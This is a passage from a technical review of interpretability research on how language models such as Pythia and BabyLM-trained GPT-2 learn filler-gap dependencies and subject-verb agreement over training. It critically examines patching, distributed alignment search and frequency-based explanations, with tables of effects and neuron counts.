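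The constructions looked especially alike at the verb. When Boguraev and colleagues trained a direction on six constructions and tested it there on the seventh, it did not do significantly worse than directions trained on the seventh itself. Changing the filler from a person ("who") to a thing ("what") mattered much more, lowering the log-odds effect by about 4.3, against an average of 9.1, even though linguists don't usually expect that change to affect the sentence's structure.

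In a second experiment, Boguraev and colleagues trained each direction on a single construction and tested it on all seven. They then scored each construction as a source (how widely its direction worked elsewhere) and as a receiver (how well other constructions' directions worked on it). Rare constructions tended to be better receivers and common ones better sources, although the relationship for sources was weak. The researchers explain that common constructions appear often enough in training for a model to develop robust mechanisms for them, and that the model processes rare constructions with the mechanisms of similar, common ones.

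This account describes training, but the experiments used only finished models. The evidence for frequency is also thin, since it comes from only seven constructions and two of them don't fit. Relative clauses are the most common construction but transfer poorly to others. Topicalization and pseudo-clefts have the same count, yet pseudo-clefts receive a lot of transfer from other constructions and topicalization receives little. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to grammatical similarity. Pseudo-clefts begin with a question word, as embedded questions do, while topicalization begins with a full phrase such as "the boy".

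They have some independent support for this. The effect at the verb averaged 7.1, and it was about 4.1 higher when the two constructions were embedded under the same type of phrase. They also don't rule out that transformers are inherently better at some constructions, regardless of frequency.

### Three attention heads in Pythia 1B

Kumon and Yanaka looked for the individual components responsible for the same seven constructions. They relied mainly on activation patching because, unlike DAS, it needs no training and so can't overfit to a narrow set of sentences. Their templates draw on a vocabulary of 4,275 words and use several fillers and several possible outputs, so that a mechanism specific to the word "who" wouldn't pass for a general one. They scored each construction on 200 examples, half from a second template with different words. As a control, they used factual sentences such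 as "Paris is the capital of", where the related words are a similar distance apart but the model has to recall a fact.

In Pythia 1B, three of the 128 attention heads stand out at the verb: 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2. The first number is the layer and the second is the head within it, both counted from zero. The same heads matter across the filler-gap constructions, while the factual control gives a different pattern. Kumon and Yanaka describe three stages:

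1. In the early layers, MLP blocks at the filler encode its grammatical role.
2. The three heads, in layers 7 and 9, move this information to the verb. The effect of patching the residual stream there rises sharply around layer 7.
3. In the later layers, MLP blocks at the verb turn the information into a prediction, such as "." instead of "her".

The same three heads also had high scores on 20 natural sentences with embedded questions, so the result is not just a product of the templates. Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B and two models from Google's Gemma 3 family also use a shared mechanism for these constructions. These models all have more layers than Pythia 1B, and the processing takes place in earlier layers.

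The method doesn't find shared mechanisms in every case. Kumon and Yanaka also tested eight contexts that allow words such as "any" and "ever", including negation, questions and conditionals. The important components differed from one context to another.

To check that the three heads matter outside the templates used for patching, Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' activations by a constant $\alpha$ and ran the model on BLiMP, a benchmark that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. The model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Values of $\alpha$ above 1 improved or maintained accuracy on filler-gap items. Accuracy rose steadily between $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 1.5$ for all but one of the item types that had room for improvement. The items included missing subjects and missing objects of prepositions, whereas the patching data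 contained only missing objects of verbs.

Amplifying the heads did not noticeably improve the model on most other grammatical phenomena, but it did help with subject-verb agreement when another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "the author next to the senators is good". Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may track hierarchical structure in general. If so, a lot of text besides filler-gap sentences helps train them, and the frequency of any one construction may have little influence on when they form.

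### Two constructions at six checkpoints

Kumon and Yanaka compared embedded questions after "know" with pseudo-clefts over the training of Pythia 1B. They patched the residual stream and the attention heads at six checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The effects of patching grew throughout training for both constructions. The residual-stream effects were close to their final level by step 4,000 (about 8 billion tokens) for embedded questions, but were still below it at step 10,000 (about 21 billion tokens) for pseudo-clefts.

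The attention heads showed the same order, but approached their final levels faster than the residual stream in both constructions. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that both constructions eventually use the same mechanism, and that how it develops depends on how frequent each construction is. They report a consistent trend in the other filler-gap constructions and in the MLP blocks.

They also found that effects grew faster in earlier layers than in later ones, and suggest that the model builds the mechanism starting from the lowest layers. The residual-stream results are weak evidence for this. Patching the stream at the filler in the lowest layer amounts to swapping the word, so at every checkpoint the effect there is close to the whole model's sensitivity to the swap. It would rise as soon as the model began to distinguish "who" from "that", regardless of which layers were responsible. Separate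 scores for the attention and MLP outputs of the lower layers are a better test of the order in which layers develop.

### How much rarer pseudo-clefts are

Kumon and Yanaka cite Boguraev and colleagues for the claim that embedded questions are about 15 times as frequent as pseudo-clefts. But the published counts are 308 embedded questions and 6 pseudo-clefts, a ratio of about 51. The figure of 15 may come from the wrong row of the table, since ordinary clefts occur 20 times, which gives a ratio of 15.4. Because the pseudo-clefts are so few, sampling error alone would allow a true ratio anywhere from about 24 to 140.

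A larger gap in frequency would not weaken the direction of the result, but it changes what the theories of learning time predict. If embedded questions take 4,000 steps, the rules from the previous section give these times for pseudo-clefts:

| Assumption | Steps if 15 times rarer | Steps if 51 times rarer | Fits the result at step 10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning time proportional to $1/p$ | 60,000 | 205,000 | Yes |
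| Learning time proportional to $1/\sqrt{p}$ | 15,500 | 28,700 | Yes |
| A queue of two skills | 8,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Adam, private parameters, many examples per batch | about 4,000 | about 4,000 | No |

The experiment can't distinguish the first two rules, because Kumon and Yanaka examined no checkpoint between steps 10,000 and 143,000. It shows only that pseudo-clefts took more than 2.5 times as long as embedded questions. With a 51-fold difference in frequency, any rule of the form $T \propto p^{-a}$ fits if $a$ is above about 0.23. A longer queue, in which direct questions and clefts come before pseudo-clefts, would also fit.

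If $1/p$ and the ratio of 51 are both right, the pseudo-cleft mechanism would still be developing when training ended at step 143,000, and its "final" level would only be the level it had reached by then. The Pythia release includes 132 checkpoints in the gap. Testing three or four of them, for example at steps 20,000, 40,000 and 100,000, would narrow the possibilities considerably.

The last row of the table helps show how frequency could have caused the delay. Assuming 20 tokens per sentence, EWT contains about 330,000 tokens, and one Pythia step covers about six times as many. If pseudo-clefts were as common in the Pile as in EWT, each step would include about 38 of them, along with 1,900 embedded questions. At that rate, the simple model of Adam with private parameters predicts a delay of about 1 per cent, and at a tenth of that rate, about 12 per cent. So if frequency caused the delay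 of more than 150 per cent, it did so through interference from other text or a queue of other skills, and not merely by leaving batches without examples.

All these estimates depend on a treebank that Pythia wasn't trained on. EWT consists of web text, while the Pile also includes large amounts of computer code, books and scientific papers. Embedded questions are probably more common than pseudo-clefts in both, but the ratio could be quite different. The EWT count also includes all embedded questions, while the test sentences only include those missing the object of a verb. Parsing a sample of Pythia's training batches would give counts from the model's actual training data.

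### Differences other than frequency

Even with better counts, the comparison would have a problem, because embedded questions and pseudo-clefts probably aren't equally difficult. After "the man knows who the teacher liked", the model has to predict a full stop, one of the most common tokens in English. After "who the dancer is listening to", it has to predict a verb such as "is". To do that, it must recognise that an object is missing and that the clause is the subject of a sentence that still has no main verb. Learning to recognise the second could take extra time however common the construction is.

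The cue is also less reliable. A text that begins "who the dancer is listening to" could continue "is you", but it could also continue "doesn't matter" or be a heading. In Kumon and Yanaka's templates, the pseudo-cleft is the only one of the seven constructions whose filler is the first word of the text, and transformers often process the first token differently from the others. Any of these differences could slow the growth of the log-odds effect or change its final level. For example, if the model's probability for "is" kept rising, pseudo-clefts would appear to converge late even if the components had stopped changing.

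A comparison across all seven constructions would help to separate frequency from these peculiarities. If frequency sets the order, direct questions should converge between embedded questions and clefts, and topicalization at about the same time as pseudo-clefts. Kumon and Yanaka show patching maps for every construction, but they report no convergence dates, ranking or correlation and say only that the trend is consistent. One template might also need correcting before the comparison. In their relative clause example, the model should predict a full stop after "the customer who the lady sounded like", which isn't yet a sentence. In Boguraev and colleagues' version, the expected continuation is correctly a verb.

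Kumon and Yanaka ran each experiment once. Patching involves no training, so repeating it on the same sentences would change little. The single training run of Pythia 1B is a greater source of uncertainty, since another run could produce a different delay. Repeating the analysis on checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B would be a partial check, because that model had different starting parameters but saw the same text in the same order.

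This experiment did not vary the training text, so it shows only a correlation, based mainly on one pair of constructions. The result supports the weaker version of the frequency hypothesis, that models tend to learn frequent patterns earlier, but it barely tests the stronger version, because that would require comparing two patterns of equal difficulty.

### One mechanism at two speeds

It may seem odd that a shared mechanism can converge at different times for different constructions, because an attention head has only one set of parameters. If heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 had stopped changing by step 4,000, they had stopped changing for pseudo-clefts as well.

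The most likely explanation is that a head's patching score also depends on the layers before and after it. The early layers have to give the head a usable signal, and the later layers have to turn its output into the right prediction. In a crude model, the score is the product of three numbers, one each for the early layers, the head and the later layers, and each number is 1 when that stage is complete. At step 4,000, all three might be 1 for embedded questions. For pseudo-clefts, the head would also be at 1, but the early layers might be at 0.8 and the later layers at 0.5. The head would then have only 40 per cent of its final effect on pseudo-clefts, even though the head itself would not change any further.

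This would fit the shared-component account from the previous section, in which the shared part forms when the common constructions are learned and the parts specific to each construction form later. The six counts in the table add up to 926 filler-gap constructions. Pseudo-clefts make up 0.6 per cent of these, so they can have had little influence on when the heads formed. The delay in learning pseudo-clefts probably comes from the parts they don't share with other constructions, such as the neurons needed to predict "is" after a complete subject clause.

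The speed of the attention heads only partly supports this account. In pseudo-clefts, the heads approached their final effect sooner than the residual stream did, as we would expect if the heads developed before other components. But the same was true of embedded questions, which have no delay to explain. If the shared-component account is right, the difference between heads and stream should be larger for pseudo-clefts, but Kumon and Yanaka don't report its size for either construction. A simpler explanation for the difference is that the residual stream contains the output of every component, so its effect can keep growing as long as any of them is still improving.

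Extensive sharing also makes it harder to explain the delay by frequency alone. Suppose every pair of constructions has an overlap of 0.5 in the previous section's formula for indirect evidence. With the EWT counts as frequencies, pseudo-clefts start training with 6 + 0.5 × 920 = 466 units of signal, and embedded questions start with 308 + 0.5 × 618 = 617. Embedded questions would then be learned only 1.3 times as fast at first, despite being 51 times as frequent. Pseudo-clefts would get less help as the model mastered the common constructions, so the delay could grow later, but a delay of more than 2.5 times suggests that some important part of what the model has to learn is not shared so widely.

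Researchers could test these possibilities with the existing checkpoints. They could divide each head's effect by the effect of swapping the whole sentence. If the heads' share of the pseudo-cleft effect has reached its final value by step 4,000, the later growth probably comes from other components or from the model's increasing confidence. They could also copy the later MLP blocks from the finished model into the model at step 4,000. If its performance on pseudo-clefts then jumps, those blocks were what it lacked.

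A third experiment would test Boguraev and colleagues' idea that models reuse the mechanisms of common constructions for rare ones. If they are right, a direction found on embedded questions should begin to work on pseudo-clefts before a direction found on pseudo-clefts works well on embedded questions. Desai and Nair tested transfer this way in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, using questions and topicalization at successive checkpoints of a model trained on roughly as much text as a child encounters.

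## Questions and topicalization in a model trained on child-scale text

Pythia 1B is trained on roughly 3,000 times as much language as a child encounters by the age of 12. Desai and Nair looked for filler-gap mechanisms in a model trained on only about as much language as a child encounters. They compared a common construction, the ordinary question ("Who did the teacher like?"), with topicalization ("Actually, the author the teacher liked"), which they describe as almost absent from speech to children. After 100 million tokens, the two were nearly level, whereas topicalization should have lagged far behind if each construction's own frequency determined when its mechanism formed.

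### The model and its training text

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on no more text than a child could plausibly encounter. Its larger corpus has about 100 million words from conversations with children, adult speech, children's television subtitles, simplified Wikipedia articles and other sources. The organisers released checkpoints of a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 Small architecture, trained on this corpus. Desai and Nair examined 19 of them, one every million tokens up to 10 million and then one every 10 million up to 100 million. The full training run made ten passes through the corpus, for a total of a billion tokens, so these checkpoints cover only the first pass.

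Nobody has counted topicalizations in this corpus. In the web treebank that Boguraev and colleagues used, direct questions are 14 times as common as topicalizations, and the ratio is probably higher in speech to children. In *What Exactly do Children Receive in Language Acquisition?*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic detector over 2.8 million utterances from recorded conversations with children. Direct questions were about ten times as common as embedded questions or relative clauses, whereas in the web treebank they are the rarest of the three. If frequent constructions are learned first, a model trained on speech to children should learn direct questions before embedded ones, and a model trained on web text should learn them in the opposite order.

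### Three predictions

Desai and Nair used distributed alignment search (DAS) and made three predictions:

- The model would have a strong filler-gap mechanism by 100 million tokens, but not before 10 million.
- A direction found on one construction would work better on that construction than on the other. It would also work better when both fillers were people or both were things.
- Directions would transfer from questions to topicalization, but not the other way, because questions are far more common.

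They trained a direction on 2,000 sentence pairs at each of the 12 layers and six token positions, then took the largest log-odds effect across the layers. They repeated this with at least six random seeds, which appear to vary only the search for directions, so the results all appear to come from one training run of the language model.

The largest effect was about 0.8 at 1 million tokens and about 3 at 10 million, and it passed 8 after about 50 million. At 100 million tokens, the four combinations of training and test construction gave these averages:

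| Direction trained on | Tested on | Largest log-odds effect |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 10.56 |
| Topicalization | Topicalization | 9.79 |
| Topicalization | Questions | 7.82 |
| Questions | Topicalization | 6.21 |

The first two predictions held. Directions worked better on their own construction, by 1.33 on average over the 19 checkpoints and by about 3.2 at the last one. Matching people with people and things with things added about 0.7.

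The third prediction failed, because topicalization transferred to questions better than questions did to topicalization. This is partly because questions are easier to shift in general. As a share of the effect achieved by the target construction's own direction, transfer was 74 per cent from topicalization to questions and 63 per cent from questions to topicalization. Desai and Nair suggest that the model develops a specialised representation for questions, which it sees often, and falls back on a more general one for topicalization.

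They also looked at nine later checkpoints, up to a billion tokens, but they describe the results inconsistently. They write in the text that the asymmetry disappears and transfer has similar effects in both directions, but in a caption they write that the asymmetry persists and slightly increases.

### How large a lag frequency predicts

The transfer result is weak evidence against the frequency hypothesis, because the direction of transfer does not show which construction the model learned first. A model could learn questions first and still represent them in a way that transfers poorly. It is more relevant to compare the two constructions' own effects, which are in the first two rows of the table.

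If topicalization follows the same learning curve as questions, but stretched in time, its effect at 100 million tokens should match the effect for questions at an earlier point in training. If questions are 14 times as common and learning time is proportional to $1/p$, that point is about 7 million tokens, which predicts an effect below 3. If learning time is instead proportional to $1/\sqrt{p}$, the point is about 27 million tokens, which predicts an effect between 3 and 8. The measured effect was 9.79, or 93 per cent of the effect for questions. A larger difference in frequency would put both predictions further below the measured effect.

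So if the measurements are sound, the model can't have learned its mechanism for topicalization only from examples of topicalization. The obvious explanation is that topicalization and questions share a mechanism, which the transfer results support. This would also fit the Pythia comparison, where the rare construction lagged but used the same attention heads as the common one. Topicalization could still have lagged by a smaller amount here, since effects within each construction kept growing until about 500 to 700 million tokens and Desai and Nair don't report when either one converged.

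Transfer between the two constructions levelled off after 100 million tokens, while the effects within each construction kept growing. This suggests that the constructions became more specialised, although the model may simply have become more confident on each of them. Desai and Nair instead suggest that the model may start with representations tied to particular constructions and generalise only after much more input.

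### Whether the directions belong to the model

DAS finds effects even in an untrained model, so the effect of 0.8 at 1 million tokens may not reflect a mechanism. Desai and Nair tested on held-out sentences, but these came from the same templates and word lists as the training sentences. They also report no control task with arbitrary continuations.

The question direction achieved 63 per cent of the effect of topicalization's own direction when applied to topicalization, which is some evidence that it doesn't just exploit a quirk of the question template. However, both constructions end the sentence after the verb, so a direction that represented only the end of the sentence would transfer too. Because questions end with a question mark and topicalized sentences with a full stop, such a direction might lose some of its effect, which would make the constructions look more specialised than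 they are. Desai and Nair acknowledge that punctuation may be a confound, but they report no control for it like the one in Boguraev and colleagues' study.

The search for directions may also account for some of the growth. The directions were undertrained with 400 training examples, the default in Boguraev and colleagues' code. Desai and Nair found that the effect levelled off at around 2,000 examples, but they tested this on the checkpoint at 100 million tokens. Earlier checkpoints might need more examples, in which case their measured effects would be too low.

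Taking the largest effect over all layers causes a different problem, because at the verb this includes the last layer, where a swap acts almost directly on the output. The maximum can therefore be high because the model distinguishes the two sentences, even if it does so differently for each construction. One might depend on layer 5 and the other on layer 10, and the maximum would be the same. The maximum could also hide sudden changes. Arora and colleagues concluded that Pythia 1B learns its filler-gap mechanism in discrete stages, whereas Desai and Nair's curves rise steadily. If the intermediate layers and positions developed one after another, a maximum taken near the output might still grow smoothly. Separate curves for each layer would show whether this happened.

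### Earlier evidence from output probabilities

Earlier research on models' output probabilities gave more support to the idea that frequency matters. In *How well do LSTM language models learn filler-gap dependencies?*, Ozaki, Yurovsky and Levin (2022) tested two LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. One was trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, close to the size of the BabyLM corpus.

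They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word. A model that has learned the dependency should find a gap less surprising when there is a filler, and an object more surprising. The licensing score adds these two effects together:

$$\big[S(\text{object} \mid \text{filler}) - S(\text{object} \mid \text{no filler})\big] - \big[S(\text{gap} \mid \text{filler}) - S(\text{gap} \mid \text{no filler})\big]$$

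Both models did best on embedded questions and worst on topicalization, where the filler often made sentences with a gap more surprising. Ozaki and colleagues then counted the five constructions in two collections of annotated text, the Wall Street Journal and the Brown corpus, which covers a wider range of older writing.

| Construction | Example | Wall Street Journal | Brown | How well learned |
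|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | Clara knows what Mary bought | 146 | 280 | Best |
| Tough-movement | These books are impossible to finish | 79 | 36 | Fourth |
| Cleft | It was books that Mary bought | 65 | 108 | Second or third |
| Comparative | Mary bought more books than John bought | 41 | 9 | Second or third |
| Topicalization | These books, Mary bought | 14 | 119 | Worst |

With the Wall Street Journal counts, the correlation between frequency and learning ranged from 0.65 to 0.86 in strength, depending on the model and the measure. With the Brown counts, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.52. The results differ because topicalization is the rarest construction in one collection and the second most common in the other. Even the Wall Street Journal counts don't predict the order of the middle three constructions, since tough-movement is the most frequent of them but the models learned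 it least well. With only five constructions to compare, Ozaki and colleagues ran no significance tests, and they call for testing more constructions before anyone relies on the correlation. They tested only finished models, so they measured how well the models learned each construction, but not when.

*Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies* (2019) similarly reports that the models learned the dependency more strongly for gaps in more frequent positions. Among gaps that stood for a subject, object or indirect object, 75.6 per cent were subjects, 23.7 per cent objects and 0.7 per cent indirect objects. But a subject gap also comes soonest after its filler, so distance could produce the same order. Speech to children could separate the two explanations. In a hand-annotated sample that Zhou and colleagues used, direct questions had 4,464 object gaps and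 716 subject gaps. A model trained on such speech should learn object questions first if frequency determines the order, but subject questions first if distance does.

### BabyLM models and children

In *Mind the Gap*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with the GPT-2 Small architecture on BabyLM corpora of 10 and 100 million words, then tested them using licensing scores. The model trained on the smaller corpus showed no statistically significant licensing in any construction. The model trained on the larger corpus learned the dependency for object gaps, even across long intervening phrases, but not for gaps after a preposition. Each construction was tested with only 20 sets of sentences, so the tests may have been too weak to detect some effects. All the constructions were variants of embedded questions, so the results can't show whether the model learned common constructions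 before rare ones.

Learning looked less stable when measured by these output probabilities than by Desai and Nair's log-odds effects. When Chang and colleagues trained the 100-million-word model for 15 passes instead of stopping after five or six, the object-gap result disappeared, and it only partly returned at 20 passes.

Both groups compare their models with children. The BabyLM organisers estimate that 10 million words corresponds to the input of a child aged between two and five, and Desai and Nair cite experiments in which infants of 18 months are already sensitive to filler-gap dependencies. They conclude that the model needs far more language than a child does. Their own checkpoint at 10 million tokens is weak evidence for this, because the model was only 1 per cent of the way through its training. Chang and colleagues' smaller model is a fairer comparison, since it went over its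 10 million words nine or ten times and still showed no significant licensing. However, there is no common scale for comparing an infant's behaviour with a log-odds effect. Frequency and difficulty are also hard to separate in research on children because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, direct questions are both more common and structurally simpler than embedded questions and relative clauses.

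### How probabilities and interventions can disagree

Ozaki and colleagues' models failed on topicalization, while Desai and Nair found an effect for it almost as large as for questions. The models and sentences were different, but the measures could also disagree about a single model. Write $b$ for the sentence without a filler and $s$ for the one with it. If the possible continuations are "him" and ".", the licensing score becomes

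$$\log\left(\frac{p(\text{him} \mid b)}{p(\text{.} \mid b)} \cdot \frac{p(\text{.} \mid s)}{p(\text{him} \mid s)}\right)$$

This is the log-odds effect of swapping the whole sentence. DAS keeps the left fraction but replaces the right one with probabilities from the patched model. The two measures therefore differ whenever swapping one direction has a different effect from giving the model the other sentence.

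Suppose the model gives "him" a probability of 0.10 and "." a probability of 0.02 without a filler, and 0.08 and 0.03 with one. It still prefers "him" when there is a filler, and its licensing score is only log(5 × 0.375) = 0.63. DAS might nevertheless find a direction that changes the probabilities to 0.005 for "him" and 0.60 for ".", giving an effect of log(5 × 120) = 6.40. This can happen because DAS changes only that direction and leaves out the other differences between the sentences, which together have the opposite effect. The model's output can also be right even though no single direction has much effect, if the information is spread over many directions.

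Desai and Nair don't report the model's ordinary probabilities on their test sentences. With those probabilities, they could divide each DAS effect by the licensing score. A ratio far above 1 for topicalization would suggest that DAS had found a way to change the model's output rather than the mechanism the model uses.

The wording of the sentences may be just as important. "Actually, the author the teacher liked" could begin "Actually, the author the teacher liked was at the party", where "the teacher liked" is a relative clause. On that reading, the next word should be a verb, and "him" is very unlikely. The log-odds effect compares only "him" with ".", so it could be large even if the model gave most of its probability to "was". In that case, the model would be using what it had learned from relative clauses, which are common, and the experiment would be weak evidence about a rare construction.

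Ozaki and colleagues put a comma after the filler in their sentences ("These books, Mary bought last month"). The comma makes the relative clause reading much less likely, and their models failed on these sentences. Adding the comma to Desai and Nair's sentences and recording the probability of "was" at each checkpoint would show how much of the apparent learning of topicalization comes from relative clauses.

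## Subject-verb agreement: learned early, then reorganised

The filler-gap studies don't establish whether the components behind a behaviour early in training are the same ones that produce it at the end. Yao and colleagues investigated this for subject-verb agreement, a simpler piece of grammar. Their models learned agreement within about 2,000 steps, but how they produced it kept changing for tens of thousands more. There can therefore be several plausible points in training when a mechanism could be said to have formed, and whether frequency determines the order in which mechanisms form may depend on which point one compares.

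Yao and colleagues followed Pythia 1B and ten runs of Pythia 410M, nine of them from PolyPythias, through training. Their sentences place another noun, the distractor, between the subject and the verb. The verb should be "is" after "The key to the cabinets" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinets". They used 400 minimal pairs to find the components involved and another 192 to test those components.

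### Necessity, sufficiency and k50

All the measures start from the agreement gap, the average log-odds in favour of the base sentence's verb. In the notation of the log-odds effect, the gap on each sentence is

$$G^b = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y_b \mid b)}{p(y_s \mid b)}\right] \qquad G^s = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y_b \mid s)}{p(y_s \mid s)}\right]$$

A model that handles agreement correctly has a positive $G^b$ and a negative $G^s$.

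A set of components $C$ is necessary to the extent that the gap disappears without it. To test this, Yao and colleagues replace the components' activations with their averages over many sentences, which removes any information about this particular subject:

$$\text{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G^b}$$

Its sufficiency is the share from the earlier worked example, the effect of patching the components divided by the effect of swapping the whole sentence:

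$$\text{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^b - G^s}$$

For the final circuit in Pythia 1B, $G^b$ is 3.48 and $G^s$ is −3.48. Averaging the circuit's activations reduces the gap to 0.76, so necessity is 2.72/3.48, or 78 per cent. Swapping in the source activations moves the gap to −2.29, so sufficiency is 5.77/6.96, or 83 per cent.

Intervening on every neuron in turn would be slow, so Yao and colleagues first rank the neurons with a method called relevance patching (RelP). It multiplies a neuron's activation $v_n$ by the gradient of the agreement gap for that pair, $m$:

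$$\text{RelP}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[v_n(b)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v_n(b)}\right]$$

If a neuron has an activation of 2 and each extra unit would widen the gap by 0.05, its score is 0.1. An ordinary gradient can be misleading because it describes only tiny changes, and later layers may respond differently to large ones. RelP instead computes the gradient in a simplified copy of the network that holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed and treats each neuron's response as linear. The scores are still estimates, so the researchers check the top-ranked neurons by intervening on them.

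With $C_k$ as the $k$ top-ranked neurons at the subject, the size of this part of the circuit is

$$k_{50} = \min\{k : \min(\text{Nec}(C_k), \text{Suff}(C_k)) \ge 50\%\}$$

In practice, Yao and colleagues tested only powers of two and interpolated between them, so small differences in $k_{50}$ mean little.

### Correct behaviour by step 2,000

Yao and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the model prefers the right verb in both sentences. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, and a model that always prefers the same verb would score zero. At steps 256 and 512, the models always preferred the singular, and none reached 2 per cent.

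By step 2,000, median accuracy across the ten 410M runs was 96.9 per cent, with a range from 88.5 to 100, and Pythia 1B scored 99.0 per cent. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen slightly, to a median of 91.7 per cent across the 410M runs and 94.8 per cent in Pythia 1B. Pythia 1B's remaining errors were in sentences where the distractor and the subject differ in number. Yao and colleagues call the better result at step 2,000 "somewhat mysterious". Over the same period, the agreement gap in Pythia 1B grew from 3.21 to 3.48, which means the model typically gave the right verb about 25 times the probability of the wrong one at step 2,000 and about 32 times at the end.

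*Crosscoding Through Time* reports similar timing on different test sentences. Pythia 1B's accuracy on agreement in BLiMP rose from near chance at 128 million tokens, or about step 60, to above 90 per cent at 4 billion, or about step 2,000. The model seemed to learn agreement with irregular plurals earlier, by about 1 billion tokens, than agreement across a distracting clause. We can't tell whether that order reflects frequency or difficulty, because there are no counts of the two kinds of sentence.

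### The early preference for the singular

Yao and colleagues don't explain the early singular preference, but word frequency is a plausible cause. A model that has learned only how common each word is will give the more common verb form a higher probability after every subject, and in ordinary English "is" and "was" are more common than "are" and "were".

The single-word stage described earlier comes at about this time. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, place it after a few hundred updates. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) identifies a direction inside Pythia models that encodes word frequencies. This direction is absent before training and forms within the first few thousand steps.

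At step 512, the models always chose the singular verb, whether the distractor was singular or plural. A model that relied on the immediately preceding word would tend to choose "are" after "doctors" and "is" after "doctor", so these models seem not to have reached the next stage, where predictions follow two-word sequences.

One pair of test verbs, "has" and "have", would make a sharper test. "Have" is generally more common, partly because it is also the infinitive, so a model following word frequency should prefer the plural for that pair. Yao and colleagues don't give separate results for each verb.

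Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 models with the GPT-2 architecture on Wikipedia text and found the opposite bias, a preference for plural verbs early in training. Word frequency could explain this too. The plural form of most English verbs is also the infinitive, as in "they greet" and "to greet", so it is usually more common than the singular "greets". If most of the test sentences used such verbs, the two results would be consistent.

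Even if this explanation is right, it concerns the frequency of individual verb forms, not of constructions. It would explain which wrong answer the models give before they learn agreement, but not when they learn it. To show that verb frequency has a causal effect, researchers need to change it in the training text, as they have done with a model called BERT in experiments described later.

### Fewer neurons for the same behaviour

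After step 2,000, the number of subject neurons needed to control agreement fell sharply. The medians below are calculated from the counts for individual runs.

| Step | $k_{50}$ in Pythia 410M, median of ten runs | Range | $k_{50}$ in Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 473 | 345–766 | 555 |
| 5,000 | 154 | 68–357 | 83 |
| 8,000 | 51 | 29–349 | 42 |
| 18,000 | 20 | 14–178 | 21 |
| 50,000 | 16 | 9–58 | 41 |
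| 143,000 | 22 | 6–255 | 31 |

Yao and colleagues call this sparsification. In most runs, it was nearly complete by step 18,000, about an eighth of the way through training. The smaller sets were mostly subsets of the larger ones. In Pythia 1B, all 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 had been among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the set at the end of training.

The later trend is not uniform across runs. Between steps 50,000 and 143,000, $k_{50}$ rose in four of the ten 410M runs. Two of these, seeds 3 and 4, are the outliers identified in PolyPythias, and their counts rebounded when their loss spiked, around steps 83,000 and 123,000. But the counts for seeds 2 and 9 also rose, from 23 to 48 and from 36 to 58, without a loss spike.

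None of seed 3's 12 neurons from step 50,000 was in its final set of 30, but its agreement behaviour survived the loss spike. Its accuracy on agreement alone would not have revealed that the most important neurons had all changed. Seed 4 kept only one of its 35 neurons and lost much of its ability to do agreement. It relearned the task, but training ended before its circuit had shrunk again.

$k_{50}$ counts only neurons at the subject, so it would also fall if computation moved to other positions, as some apparently did. At step 2,000 in Pythia 1B, the highest RelP score at the subject was about five times the highest score at the position where the model predicts the verb. By the end of training, the highest score was at the prediction position.

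A separate check suggests that the concentration is nevertheless real. The researchers took a pool of 1,024 highly ranked neurons, which seems to include other positions, and measured the share of the pool's contribution that came from the top 16. Between step 2,000 and the end of training, this share rose from 12 to 52 per cent for necessity and from 18 to 65 per cent for sufficiency.

### Different heads for the same job

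Information about the subject's number also has to reach the position where the model predicts the verb. In Pythia 1B, one route for this information replaced another during training. The table gives each head's necessity or sufficiency, whichever is lower. L15H7 means head 7 in layer 15.

| Step | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.5% | 48.4% | below 2% |
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | below 4% |
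| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Yao and colleagues tested whether neurons changed route as well. They intervened on each neuron twice, the second time preventing the change from passing through a particular head. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, the important neurons worked mostly through L15H7. Many then worked through both L15H7 and L13H7 for a while, and by the end most worked through L13H7. The layer 15 heads get grammatical number almost entirely from the subject, while L13H7 increasingly gets some of it from the preposition, where earlier layers have presumably copied it.

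None of the models had the same top three heads at steps 2,000 and 143,000. However, four of the ten 410M runs kept the same leading head, so the main route often changes, but not always. In the other six runs, the new leading head was in an earlier layer in three, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one.

Yao and colleagues don't know why the heads change, but Pythia's design suggests one possible reason. Within each layer, the attention heads and the MLP block read the same input, so no neuron can process the output of a head in the last layer. L15H7 therefore has to favour the right verb directly, whereas L13H7 can pass on whether the subject is singular or plural to neurons in layers 14 and 15, which can turn that into a prediction. This would explain a move towards earlier layers, but not the two runs in which the lead moved to a later layer.

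The agreement circuit may also overlap slightly with the filler-gap mechanism. Head 7.6, one of the three that Kumon and Yanaka identified, is among the five most important heads for agreement in Pythia 1B from step 2,000 onwards, though its score never exceeds 8 per cent. That fits their finding that amplifying the three heads improves agreement across an intervening noun.

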